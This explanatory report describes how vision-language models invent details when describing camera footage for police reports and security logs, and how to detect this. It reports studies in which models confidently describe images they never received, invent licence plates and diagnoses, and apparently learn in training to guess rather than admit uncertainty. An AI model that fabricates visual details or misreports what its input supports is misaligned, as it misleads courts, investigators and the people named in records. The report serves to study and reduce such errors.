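# Invented details in AI descriptions of camera footage: how they enter incident records and how to keep them out

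## From camera clip to written record

Some cameras now come with software that describes in words what they record. The owner of a doorbell camera might get a message that a person left a package on the porch, where an older camera would have reported only motion. Police officers in some American cities start their reports from drafts that software generates from body-camera recordings. When the software works from the images, it uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video frames together with text and produces text.

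The descriptions are often right, but they sometimes mention a garment, an object or a movement that the source footage (the original recording) contradicts or does not support. Such a statement is a false detail, and researchers say a model that produces one is "hallucinating". A false detail on a phone screen mostly causes brief distress. It matters more in an incident record, a stored account of an event that others later rely on, such as a police report, a security log or a workplace accident file.

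In outline, a VLM converts each frame into numbers, places these next to the instruction, and builds its answer a word or part of a word at a time. At every step it picks a continuation that fits both the picture and the patterns of the text it learned from. Unless the developer adds a separate check, nothing compares the finished sentence with the picture, so the sentence can include details that read naturally but have no basis in the frame.

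Many of these products use a cloud VLM, which runs on the provider's servers. The footage therefore leaves the building, and the person who keeps the record cannot inspect the model or hold it at one version. Providers can update such services without any action from the customer. Axon, an American company, makes body cameras and the software in which many police forces store their evidence. In its July release notes, Axon (2026) listed deployment dates by region and announced that the older version of its evidence software would disappear on 31 July, with no action needed from customers. That notice warned customers of a change to the user interface. A provider can replace a model in the same way, and the same clip may then yield a different description in August than it did in July.

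### From trigger to storage

A description begins with a trigger. According to *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, Google's help page for the AI service on its Nest cameras, an event starts when the camera detects motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle, but not when it detects only a sound. A body camera usually starts when the officer switches it on. Some cameras already classify what they record at this point. *Free-text search*, a white paper from the surveillance camera maker Axis Communications, describes devices that label moving objects as people or vehicles and attach a clothing colour. A wrong colour can therefore enter the data before any language model has run.

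The next step is choosing frames. According to *Gemini for Home* (Akella, 2025), software on the camera picks out keyframes (single stills that stand for a stretch of video) and metadata, and Google's cloud stores these with the event video for use in AI descriptions. Selecting frames saves time and bandwidth, but if a model receives only a few stills, it has to infer the movement between them.

The model receives the pictures or the transcript along with a prompt, the written instruction for what it should produce. In a home product, the provider writes the prompt. Police tools let the officer supply part of the input. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how this works in Draft One, the company's report-writing tool. The officer enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. If the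 agency also uses Axon's records software, Draft One takes in what the officer has already typed in the other fields of the report. An error in one of those fields can reappear as a fluent sentence in the narrative.

The model then returns its text, which in Google's service includes a short and a long description of each event. The short one goes into the phone notification, sometimes replacing earlier text, so an alert that first read "Person seen" can change to "Person rides bike outside". The service also compiles an evening summary called the Home Brief and lets the owner search past events by typing a question such as "Did something eat my plants?". One mistaken description can therefore appear in an alert, on the event's page, in the summary and in search results. Google presents the searches and summaries as a way to avoid opening every clip, so the owner may never watch the footage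 that would reveal the mistake.

The amount of human review before the text becomes a record varies a great deal. The owner of a Nest camera can give a description a thumbs up or a thumbs down, while an officer who uses Draft One has more to do. The software uploads and transcribes the audio and can generate a draft about five minutes after the recording stops. Where the audio lacked a necessary fact, the software inserts a bracketed placeholder and blocks submission until the officer has dealt with it. An agency can also have Draft One insert absurd errors for the officer to remove, such as a reference to a spy network of trained squirrels in one of Axon's samples, or require the officer to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words. Finally, the officer types his or her name under a statement that the report is accurate.

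A default setting in Axon's evidence system weakens this check. People in a new user role cannot view video or images until an administrator allows it, but they can open transcripts and, with the right permission, use Draft One. An officer without video access would have to correct the draft from memory and the transcript.

Axon's guide describes a feature, scheduled for December 2025, that keeps the original machine-written draft. The feature is off by default and saves only that draft, not the officer's later edits. An agency that leaves the feature off keeps the final report and an audit entry showing that the officer used Draft One, but not the original draft, so nobody can later work out which sentences came from the officer.

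Many people may read the finished record without having seen the footage. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* lists the main uses of police reports. Prosecutors use them in deciding whether to charge someone, officers refresh their memory from them before testifying months or years later, insurers use them to assess liability, investigators study them when someone accuses an officer of misconduct, and governments compile crime statistics from them. A judge may also see one within days of an arrest. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes a court commissioner in Arizona who reads arrest narratives to decide whether there is probable cause to hold someone in jail.

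Private records have similar readers. An employer may check a security log before disciplining a worker, and a safety investigator may start from an accident file to work out how a forklift hit a shelf. Security staff also search stored footage by appearance. Genetec's *About natural language search in Security Center SaaS*, a help page for security software, gives the example of searching for a person in a red top near the loading bay at about 3 pm. In a system that searches the written descriptions, as Google's does, a clip described with the wrong colour turns up in searches for that colour and is missed in searches for the real one.

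### Which products look at the pictures

Reports about these tools often speak of "footage" without distinguishing picture from sound. Software that works only from audio can invent a red jacket, but it can't misjudge a jacket's colour because it doesn't process the picture. Evidence about audio-only tools therefore transfers poorly to tools that analyse images, and vice versa.

Gemini for Home describes video and nine kinds of non-verbal sound, including breaking glass, barking and gunshots, but not speech. Wyze, Ring and Blink sell comparable alerts for their home cameras. The newspaper To Vima reports that Wyze introduced its version in early 2025.

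Meador (2026), in *Balancing innovation and privacy*, describes how police in Fayetteville, North Carolina, use software from the start-up Code Four. The software drafts a narrative from an officer's body-camera video and audio, the officer reviews the draft line by line, and a supervisor approves the report. A co-founder told Meador that 136 departments had signed up. Code Four says the software also uses dispatch and records data. Carahsoft, a reseller, says on its product page, *Code Four Solutions for the Public Sector*, that the drafts link back to their sources.

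These accounts all come from the company, a reseller or a customer, and none shows how much of a draft comes from the images and how much from the audio. Code Four's founders mentioned transcription first and key frames second in their launch announcement. If a Code Four draft includes a red jacket, the model may have taken that detail from a frame or from an officer saying "red jacket" near the microphone.

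Axon's Draft One works from audio. The company's May 2026 guide warns that a draft cannot include anything nobody said aloud, though elsewhere it says more loosely that drafts come from the camera's footage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote in July 2025 that the tool "does not process the video". The COPS Office (2025), the community-policing arm of the US Justice Department, described AI report writing in general similarly, saying that the footage goes to the cloud and the first draft is based on the audio. More recent sources don't suggest a change. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) describes a trial of Draft One that began on 1 October 2026 and uses transcribed audio, and Axon's press release for its new Body 5 camera still presents Draft One as a way to turn body-camera audio into drafts. An officer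 can also generate a draft without a recording, from a dictated or typed account.

Axon does analyse pictures in other products:

- Attribute Search, which Axon's *Attribute Search User Query Redaction Feedback Loop* describes, finds people in body-camera video by clothing or accessories, for instance a black hoodie, and returns thumbnails.
- AI Case Search, in beta testing in July 2026, ranks images and videos in which it detects weapons, vehicles, apparel or drug paraphernalia.
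- Axon Vision, which Axon (2026) announced in April, recognises activity in live camera feeds.
- Form One suggests entries for the fields of a report. Axon's *Form One User Suggestion Rejection Feedback Loop* names body-camera transcripts and the officer's dictation as its inputs, while Axon's *Form One Image Analysis and Image-Grounded Evaluation* adds still images that an officer submits, such as a photographed driving licence.

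Axon presents none of these as a tool that writes an incident narrative from video. Form One comes closest, since a value it takes from a still image can enter a police record once the officer accepts it. Most of the publicly known problems with AI police reports have involved Draft One or tools that work from typed or spoken accounts, so they provide little direct evidence of how well a VLM describes a body-camera image.

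### Inventions, omissions and misreadings

A hypothetical example helps separate the ways a description can go wrong. At night, a fixed camera above a car park records a figure walking between two parked cars. The clip goes to a cloud VLM, which returns "a man in a red jacket carrying a crowbar". A guard copies this description into the security log.

Suppose first that the figure's hands are empty and no crowbar appears anywhere in the clip. The description then mentions an object that isn't there, which is the most clear-cut kind of false detail.

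The jacket involves a different problem, a wrong attribute, meaning a property ascribed to a person or thing. The figure does wear a jacket, but the camera has switched to night mode. According to *Vision Portal*, Cisco Meraki's security camera documentation, night-mode footage is black and white, which rules out colour detection. The clip therefore cannot support the word "red". Even if the jacket later turns out to be red, the record would still be wrong to claim that the footage shows its colour. Axon gives a comparable example for still images, in which a model calls a driving licence expired although no expiry date is visible.

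A wrong relation or action is harder to catch, because every noun in the sentence may be correct. There may be a man and a crowbar, but the crowbar is on the ground beside one of the cars and he walks past it. "Carrying" is then false, and it is the detail that would interest a prosecutor. A home-camera user in Florida told To Vima about an alert that a person was jumping from the roof of a house, when she had stood up quickly and grabbed a hose or a broom. Models can make the same mistake without images. In a Carnegie Mellon University project described in the Federation of American Scientists memo, one model's input stated that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility but gave no reason. The model wrote in its report that the victim had refused to go.

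If a second person stands at the edge of the car-park clip and the description leaves that person out, the log misleads its readers even though every word of the description can be accurate. A reviewer who checks the description phrase by phrase will not find the omission. To find it, the reviewer has to watch the clip and look for what else is there. Draft One omits by design anything nobody says aloud, which is why Axon advises officers to narrate while they work.

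A misreading starts from something that the camera or microphone did record. To Vima describes a woman in Houston whose Wyze camera reported that her neighbour's house was on fire when it had recorded a car's brake lights in the dark. A Ring camera described a raccoon as a bear. The best-known case from policing is a misreading of audio. Sims recounts in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into a frog* that Draft One produced a report in Heber City, Utah, in which an officer became a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. The officer caught the error before submitting the report. In the car park example, a misreading would mean that the figure was actually holding an umbrella.

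If the model misreads an umbrella as a crowbar, the word "crowbar" is a false detail by the definition used here, since the footage contradicts it, but it is not an invention. The distinction matters in practice because better light or a sharper lens may prevent a misreading, while an object that the model added on its own needs a different remedy. Axon sorts Form One's errors similarly. It counts a claim that the image does not support as a hallucination, a wrong category as a misclassification, and visible information that the model left out as missed image context. Images that the software cannot classify reliably should go into a separate class, with labels such as "Cannot determine". Sorting errors this way requires the image. A reader who has only the guard's log, which mentions a man, a red jacket and a crowbar, cannot tell whether the man's hand was empty, held an umbrella or held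 a crowbar.

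## How a model comes to describe what is not there

In the guard's log, the figure in the car park is wearing a red jacket, although the night-mode camera recorded no colour. A VLM can produce such a detail while working normally, and the steps are simple enough to follow by hand.

### One word at a time

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. An image encoder turns the patches of a picture into lists of numbers, and a second component, the projector, converts these lists into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then processes a single sequence of tokens, some from the picture and some from the prompt, where a text token is a word or part of a word. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) lists the specifications of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that researchers often use for experiments. Its encoder divides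 an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a person at the far end of a car park may fill only a few of them.

At each step of its answer, the model calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability

p(yₜ | image, prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the next token and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens it has already produced. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, write the probability of a whole description as the product of all these steps. Nothing in the formula gives the image priority. It is one input among three, and the last of the three grows with every word.

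Suppose the model has written "a man in a" and the jacket shows up light grey in the frame. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each continuation is proportional to its probability given the text alone, multiplied by how well the picture fits it. The numbers here are invented:

| Next word | Probability from the text alone | Fit with the picture | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 30% | 1 | 39% |
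| blue | 25% | 1 | 32% |
| jacket (no colour) | 20% | 1 | 26% |
| black | 25% | 0.1 | 3% |

A red jacket and a blue one can both come out light grey, so the picture fits them equally well. The light tone almost rules out black, which raises "red" from 30 to 39 per cent even though the frame contains no information about hue. A real model's network computes the combined figure directly, without separate columns, but the effect is the same, and the text determines which candidate the model favours when several fit the picture equally well.

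If the software always chooses the most probable word, it will write "red" in the log. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, it may write "red" on one run and "blue" on the next for the same clip. Either way, the guard sees only the word, not the 39 per cent probability.

The model can invent the crowbar in a similar way. Once it has written "a man in a red jacket carrying a", English grammar requires a noun. The model can no longer easily describe the man's hand as empty, and nouns that suit a man between parked cars at night are more likely than others.

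How much a model relies on the picture and how much on text depends partly on attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation of the next. The model computes many sets of these weights in parallel, in units called heads. The weights in each head add up to one, so when the words already written get more weight, less is left for the picture and the prompt.

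### Words that suggest other words

The most common explanation for false details is the language prior, the expectations about wording that a model brings from its training text. Crowbars and car parks at night appear together in crime reports, so a model that mentions one is more likely to mention the other. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts from this explanation but supports it with citations, not a test of its own.

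Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested part of it. They had three open models describe more than 10,000 photographs in detail and compared the objects in each description with a list of objects known to be in the photograph. They then estimated how probable each object word would have been with a different picture but the same preceding text. When changing the picture made little difference, the object was more likely to be false. The best version of a warning score based on this difference reached an AUROC of 82.2, which means that a randomly chosen false object had about an 82% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50.

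Hoang-Xuan and colleagues got slightly better results with a score that takes less computation. They added up the attention from each object word to the words before it, which gave an average AUROC of 85.0. This attention was higher for false objects than for real ones.

This is good evidence that false objects often depend on wording. It is weaker evidence about co-occurrence, because the researchers did not count how often the words appear together in the training data. They also tested only whether an object was present, so their result applies more directly to the crowbar than to the colour of the jacket.

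### What the encoder passes on

The encoder may also discard the detail before the language model can use it. Zhang cites earlier work that traced some failures to blind spots in CLIP, a widely used image encoder, but Zhang's own experiment suggests that this is not the usual problem.

In the experiment, Zhang blurred the part of each image that a question was about. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", detection software located the spoon and blurred only that region. Zhang then measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. Across six open models and three sets of questions about visual content, they hardly changed for between 40 and 97 per cent of the samples, depending on the model and the question set. Zhang calls this the Visual Insensitivity Gap. Blurring the whole image had a much greater effect. In one model, only 6 per cent of the samples showed so little change.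 The models did use the images, but often not the part that the question was about.

To find out whether the encoder had registered the blur, Zhang trained a simple classifier on its output for 83 insensitive samples. The classifier distinguished blurred from clean images 72 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Blurring changed the models' most probable answer for only 2 to 11 per cent of the same samples. The encoder's output therefore contained information about the blur, but that information had little effect on the models' answers.

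This argument has a gap, because a classifier that detects blur shows only that the encoder registers sharpness, and a model needs more than that to name a colour or recognise a tool. The encoder might pass on the fact that something is out of focus and still have lost the difference between a crowbar and an umbrella.

In the six most worrying samples, three of the models all gave wrong answers with a stated probability above 99 per cent. Some of the answers were that an object in plain view was not there, and others gave the wrong colour. Blurring the relevant region barely changed the probabilities. A rule that accepts answers above a confidence threshold would have let through the wrong answers to all six, even if the threshold were 99 per cent.

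A model can still give the right answer without using the relevant region, because most kitchens do contain spoons. Zhang found that one model, when asked whether an object was present, made errors on 10.5 per cent of the least sensitive fifth of samples and on none of the most sensitive fifth. But on a set of questions about basic visual features, the same model made errors on 15 per cent of the least sensitive samples and 25 per cent of the most sensitive.

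### Why long descriptions go wrong more often

Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe photographs under different length limits. With a limit of 64 tokens, 21.3 per cent of the descriptions named an object that was not there, compared with 46.9 per cent at 128 tokens and 47.9 per cent at 256. The greater opportunity for error in longer texts explains only part of the increase, because the share of named objects that were false also doubled between 64 and 128 tokens, from 6.6 to 13.3 per cent. The figures changed little after 128 tokens, probably because most descriptions had already ended. Song and colleagues used ordinary photographs and did not test Google's model, but if camera services behave similarly, the long description that Google's service writes for each event deserves more suspicion than the short one.

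When LLaVA-1.5 describes a photograph, it gives the image about as much attention when naming a false object as when naming a real one at the same position in the text, and often more. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports this from tests on 5,000 photographs. The paper also confirms that attention to the image fades as the text grows, which is a popular explanation for invented details, and finds that false objects tend to come later. False objects therefore receive less attention on average, and earlier researchers relied on such averages without comparing words at the same position.

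A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose real objects receive an image attention of 0.30 early in a description and 0.10 late in it, while false objects receive 0.32 and 0.12. False objects receive more attention in both positions. But if four in five real objects come early and four in five false ones come late, the averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for false ones. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Repetition also distorts the comparison, because models attend to the image more when they first mention an object than when they mention it again, and they repeat real objects more often than false ones. Among first mentions alone, the gap between real and false objects largely vanished.

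So attention to the picture does weaken, but it weakens for accurate words as well as false ones. At least some late errors have a more ordinary explanation. A model that lists the obvious contents of a picture first will have only the doubtful ones left by the end.

Early errors may also cause later ones. If the model has written "crowbar", then "breaking into" becomes a more probable continuation, and the rest of the log entry can describe a man walking to his car as a burglar. This is possible because the model chooses each token based partly on the earlier ones. The dependence of false objects on earlier words fits this explanation but does not prove it, because Hoang-Xuan and colleagues did not check whether those words were themselves false. A direct test would replace an early error with the correct word, let the model continue and count the later errors. Zohrabi and colleagues found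 that models usually mention a false object only once, which suggests that they do not often keep describing it, though one false object could still lead to a different one.

### Descriptions of images that never arrived

In the cases so far, the model had a picture to work from. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), a group based at Stanford University, tested models without one. They built a test set called Phantom-0 from 200 open questions that each refer to an image, with ten questions in each of 20 categories. The tasks include reading a chest X-ray, identifying the species of a bird and giving the number on a licence plate. The researchers sent the questions as text only and did not mention that the image was missing. A good reply would have pointed this out or asked for the picture.

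The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants, which were among the most capable models at the end of 2025. Averaged over the categories, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers then added an instruction, of a kind common in such tests, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence. This raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models.

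The models invented specific details. When asked for a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that it was a Texas plate. It reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Two settings of the same model identified the language of a newspaper differently, one as Spanish and the other as Chinese, and each cited made-up text from the page. When three models were asked to name an object in the sky, one answered Saturn, one Mars and one the Moon. The plate would do the most damage in a police record, because an invented number can belong to a real car.

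Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage and distinguish it from a hallucination. In their usage, a model hallucinates when it adds unsupported details to a description of input it did receive, for example by mentioning a crowbar that is not in the clip. In a mirage, the whole answer rests on the false premise that the model received an image. A mirage can still be correct. A model that receives only the question "What is the man in the car park wearing?" and answers "a dark jacket" will often be right.

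The measurement has some weak points. GPT-5 flagged answers that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and the researchers counted all the others as mirages, so a general answer that described nothing would also have counted. The questions presupposed an image, which invites the error, and the researchers sometimes added "Answer based on the image" to make this clear. Presupposing an image is still a reasonable way to test camera software, because such software also sends a fixed prompt that presupposes one.

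Suppose the car-park system sends its usual instruction, "Describe the person in this clip", but the connection drops and the frames do not arrive. If the software detects the failure, it logs an error. Otherwise, the model may describe a man in a jacket, and the software will file that description alongside those of real clips, in the same format. Asadi and colleagues describe this as a silent failure. The instruction already mentions a person, and the camera's name may suggest a car park. A guard who opens the clip might find that the description happens to match reasonably well, and would then have no reason to suspect that the model never received a frame.

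How often this happens in practice is unknown. Phantom-0 is not a collection of security footage, and a camera service may reject an empty request before it reaches the model. The study still gives some reason for concern about automated systems, because the models acknowledged missing images less often through an API, the interface that other software uses to send requests, than in the providers' own chat products. When the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1", this difference disappeared. Software often generates such lines automatically, even when the attachment is missing.

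The invented content also tended to be alarming, at least in medicine. For each of five kinds of medical image, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times without supplying the image. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most frequent outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them, and heart attacks and skin cancer were common. Whether the same holds for crime would need testing, but a similar tendency in descriptions of security footage would produce invented weapons more often than invented harmless objects.

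Mirages also help explain why models can score well on tests while making poor use of pictures. On six established sets of image and video questions, four leading models kept an average of 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy after the researchers removed the images and video frames. A small language model that cannot process images, trained on the text of chest X-ray questions, outscored both the leading models and the average radiologist on a held-out test. The questions and answer options contained enough clues for models to score well without the images.

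### Rewards for answering

Asadi and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. In training, a model receives an image and a question and has to produce the expected answer. If the model can predict that answer from the wording of the question alone, it can succeed without using the image, and the training does not correct this.

A scoring rule used in training can add to the problem by rewarding guesses. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "cannot tell" both earn nothing. A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right then earns a quarter of a point on average. A model trained under this rule would learn to guess a colour for the grey jacket rather than answer "cannot tell".

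The evidence for this cause is indirect. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three question sets used in the comparison. They infer that a model behaves more cautiously when told the image is missing than when the prompt implies that there is one. The result fits their explanation, but they did not train two models under different rules and compare them, which would show whether rewards are to blame.

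Ben-Levi and colleagues think there are two kinds of mirage. In one, which they call textual bias, the model answers from the wording alone. In the other, which they call a spurious image, the model's internal state resembles the one a real picture would produce, and the answer follows from this false picture. They attribute both to training that rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, though they too present this as a hypothesis. If the distinction holds, removing telltale wording from the training data might reduce textual bias but would leave spurious images in place.

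To look for these states, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). They labelled an answer given with an image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. In two open models, the probes separated mirage-like answers from others better than chance, and better than a classifier that read only the text of the answers. The researchers found no such signal in the image encoder or the projector, which again points to the language model. But the labels are approximate, and the probes show only correlations. The argument for two separate kinds rests mainly on differences between one set of radiology questions and the other question sets.

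### Warning signs inside the model

Several of these findings have led to detectors that try to flag a false detail while the model is writing or just afterwards. Song and colleagues propose attention entropy, which measures how widely the model's attention spreads over a picture. A second program divides the image into regions such as person, car and ground. If all the attention for the word "crowbar" falls on one region, the entropy is 0, and if it spreads equally over every region, the entropy is 1. False objects tended to have higher entropy than real ones.

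HaloProbe, the detector of Zohrabi and colleagues, combines two estimates of the chance that an object is real. The first, f, comes from detailed attention patterns and the model's own confidence. The second, g, comes from the object's position in the text and how often the text repeats it. The combined probability is

fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))

If the internal signals give an object a chance of 0.3 but it appears early and several times, so that g is 0.8, the combined figure is 0.63.

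| Detector | What it reads | Reported performance | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prelim Attention Score | Attention to words already written | AUROC 85.0 on average, three models | Attention weights |
| Attention entropy | Spread of attention over the picture, combined with its total amount | AUROC 76.6 and 75.7, two models | Attention weights and a program that divides the image into regions |
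| HaloProbe | Attention, confidence, position and repetition | AUROC 93.5, one model | Attention weights, confidence data and labelled examples |
| Visual Sensitivity Index | Change in next-token probabilities after blurring | AUROC mostly 45 to 60, up to 87 on one model's science questions | Next-token probabilities and a second run |
| Mirage probes | Internal activations | 57 to 81% accuracy on matched pairs; up to 98% with a second run without the image | Activations and labelled examples |

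The figures measure performance on different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The first three detectors flag false objects in descriptions of photographs, Zhang's Visual Sensitivity Index predicts wrong answers to questions, and the mirage probes flag answers that would have been the same without the image. The 98 per cent is also less impressive than it seems, because Ben-Levi and colleagues assigned their labels by comparing runs with and without the image, and the best probes use the difference between the same two runs.

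A cloud customer who receives only the finished text cannot use any of the five as designed. The provider could run them, because it has the attention weights and activations. Zhang's index requires less access, but the customer still needs a service that returns next-token probabilities. A cruder version needs only the text output. The customer sends the same prompt with and without the image and compares the answers. If they are nearly identical, the image probably contributed little. Asadi and colleagues suggest a comparison like this, and a business that builds its own camera software could run it, but the owner of a ready-made home camera usually cannot send the second request.

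HaloProbe relies partly on two cues that any reader can see, an object's position in the description and whether it is repeated. When Zohrabi and colleagues removed these cues from the detector and used it to clean up descriptions, the share of descriptions with a false object rose from an average of 19.4 per cent to 36.1. It therefore makes sense for a reviewer to start with objects that appear only once, near the end of a long description, though most of them may still be real.

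### The dispute over the main cause

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute invented details mainly to the text that the model has already written. Song and colleagues object that research has concentrated on language and neglected how the model processes the image. They link false objects to scattered attention within the image. Zohrabi and colleagues consider average attention to the image an unreliable guide. Zhang locates the failure between the encoder and the output but cannot say where in the language model it occurs.

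Their results conflict less than their explanations. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' score adds up attention over all the preceding words, which increase in number as the description gets longer. False objects come late, so some of the score's success may reflect position, the factor that Zohrabi and colleagues found behind the apparent link with image attention. In the test with swapped pictures, which does not use attention, false objects still depended less on the image. That test therefore supports the language explanation more strongly than the score does.

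Attempts to fix the problem have not shown where the fault lies either. Song and colleagues adjusted LLaVA-1.5's attention as it wrote, which cut the share of descriptions with a false object from 47.9 to 24.2 per cent. The share of real objects that the model named also fell, from 78.1 to 68.2 per cent. With a slightly stronger adjustment, false objects appeared in only 2.6 per cent of descriptions, but mostly because the model left things out, naming just 37.8 per cent of the real objects. Xu and colleagues blame language priors, yet their remedy also adjusts attention to the picture, and it reduced the share of descriptions with a false object from 53.0 to 20.4 per cent. Adjusting attention to the picture can evidently help whether or not the fault began there.

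Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that several mechanisms produce similar-looking errors. This view seems the most plausible at present, although their evidence for it is thin. The car-park log shows why one cause need not explain every error. The model might not have added the crowbar if it had made better use of the picture, but the picture could not have revealed the colour of the jacket.

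## Faults that start in the camera or the cloud service

The camera lost the jacket's colour before the model received the clip. Other faults start before the model begins writing, some in the camera and some on the provider's servers.

### Infrared light and the colour of cloth

Most security cameras that work in the dark use near infrared, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. People can't see it, but ordinary camera sensors respond to it. Amped Software's *Infrared* (2021), an article from a company that makes forensic video software, describes the usual arrangement. By day, a filter in front of the sensor blocks infrared. At night, a mechanism moves the filter away, and LEDs around the lens often light the scene. The brightness of a point in the picture is then roughly

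brightness = ∫ L(λ) R(λ) S(λ) dλ

where L is the strength of the light at wavelength λ, R is the share of it that the cloth reflects and S is the sensitivity of the sensor. By day, the camera measures this through red, green and blue filters, and the differences between the three values give the colour. At night, the LEDs emit only a narrow band, often around 850 nanometres, and all three colour filters let through similar amounts of it. The three values come out almost equal, which leaves no information about hue.

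Infrared also changes how light or dark the cloth looks. Black dye absorbs visible light, but many dyes absorb little near infrared, so the fibre underneath reflects it back to the camera. Plain polyester reflects about 60 per cent of light on average, both in the visible range and between 800 and 1,100 nanometres, according to measurements in *Construction Strategy for Flexible and Breathable SiO2/Al/NFs/PET Composite Fabrics with Dual Shielding*, a paper on protective clothing. If the dye is transparent to infrared, a black polyester jacket can look about as light as an undyed one. In one example in *Crime-lite Applications*, by the forensic equipment maker Foster + Freeman, every dye on a patterned fabric looked lighter under infrared.

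Carbon black, another colouring, absorbs infrared as well. *Identification of Textile Fibres Using a Near Infra-Red (NIR) Camera* describes printed cloth photographed through an infrared filter. The rainbow colours in the print disappeared, while the parts with carbon-based dye stayed black. The filter passed light at 1,550 nanometres, a longer wavelength than security cameras use, but carbon absorbs at the shorter wavelengths too. Two jackets that look equally black in a shop can therefore look different in the same night-time clip, one light and the other dark.

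Forensic specialists have known about this for years and make use of it. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American standards body, suggests infrared photography for finding blood or gunshot residue on dark clothing in its *Guideline for the Use of Infrared Radiation (IR) in Forensic Photography*. Denny (2015), in *Recognising changes in visual representation of clothing in CCTV imaging*, recorded four dark garments with one security camera in visible light and in near infrared, and the tone of all four differed noticeably between the two. Four garments are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that tone in an infrared clip is not a reliable guide to tone in daylight. Amped Software advises against saying even that one object in such a clip is darker than another. Investigators can still compare infrared pictures from the same camera, and they can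 rely on the shape and position of a pattern.

This makes the light grey jacket a worse case than the earlier worked example suggested. In that example, the light tone almost ruled out black, but in infrared, black may fit the picture as well as red does. If all the candidate colours fit equally well, the probability of "red" falls from 39 to 30 per cent, its value from the text alone.

Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2025) observe in *IRGPT* that near-infrared pictures are deceptive because they resemble ordinary black-and-white photographs. A jacket that looks light grey in an ordinary black-and-white photograph is unlikely to be black. A model or a guard who mistakes an infrared picture for such a photograph will therefore rule out black, even though a black jacket can look light grey in infrared.

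VLMs also name colours in pictures that have none. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested three VLMs on greyscale pictures of 708 kinds of object, asking for the object's colour in one word. The expected answer was grey, but the models gave it for only 14.9 to 23.4 per cent of the kinds. The researchers suspect that the models instead gave the object's typical colour or a default answer. The result may not transfer fully to security logs, because a jacket has no typical colour and the one-word limit left no room to point out that the picture was black and white.

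Models may mention colour less when nobody asks about it. *MonoIR-RS* (2026) reports on six VLMs that captioned aerial infrared images. Before any special training, five of the models used a colour word in fewer than 4 per cent of captions and the sixth in 16 per cent. The images were synthetic and showed landscapes, not people, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often models mention colour when describing car park footage.

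Colour footage is safer but not fully reliable. If the switching filter sticks, a daytime camera records visible and infrared light together, and the colours look normal but are wrong. Amped Software's *Color Fidelity* (2021) notes that coloured lighting makes real colours hard to judge without a reference object in the scene, and that some video players and monitors alter colours.

### How many pixels a jacket fills

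Even in good light, a distant person may occupy too little of the frame for the details that a model reports. The number of pixels per metre at a given distance is

p = N f / (w d)

where N is the width of the picture in pixels, f the focal length of the lens, w the width of the sensor and d the distance. Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SynDORBench*, simulated a common kind of fixed camera, with a picture 1,920 pixels wide and a 2.8 mm lens. Their figures imply a sensor about 5.3 mm wide, so p is about 1,010 divided by the distance in metres. For a jacket 50 cm wide and 70 cm long and a crowbar 60 cm long and 2 cm thick, this gives:

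| Distance | Pixels per metre | Jacket, in pixels | Crowbar, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 m | 187.5 | 94 × 131 | 113 × 4 |
| 10.8 m | 93.8 | 47 × 66 | 56 × 2 |
| 23 m | 43.8 | 22 × 31 | 26 × 1 |

At 23 metres, the jacket is still a visible patch, but the crowbar is a line one pixel thick. A folded umbrella might be two pixels thick, so telling them apart depends on a single row of pixels, which noise or compression can easily change.

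An international standard for security cameras sets rough thresholds for what a viewer can make out. According to Axis' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2026), a viewer needs 80 pixels per metre to tell people from vehicles or animals. Personal characteristics are still not visible at 125. A viewer can judge a person's type, gait and behaviour at 250, and verify a known person at 500. The simulated camera reaches 250 pixels per metre only within about four metres. Axis warns that the thresholds are guidelines for human viewers, not for software.

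Yee and colleagues gave 17 VLMs synthetic pictures of a single person at the three distances in the table, and asked whether a person was there and what the person was doing. They conclude that pixel density and other physical limits strongly influenced failure, and that model size alone did not explain it. The test did not cover clothing or held objects, which usually take more detail to identify than a person's presence does.

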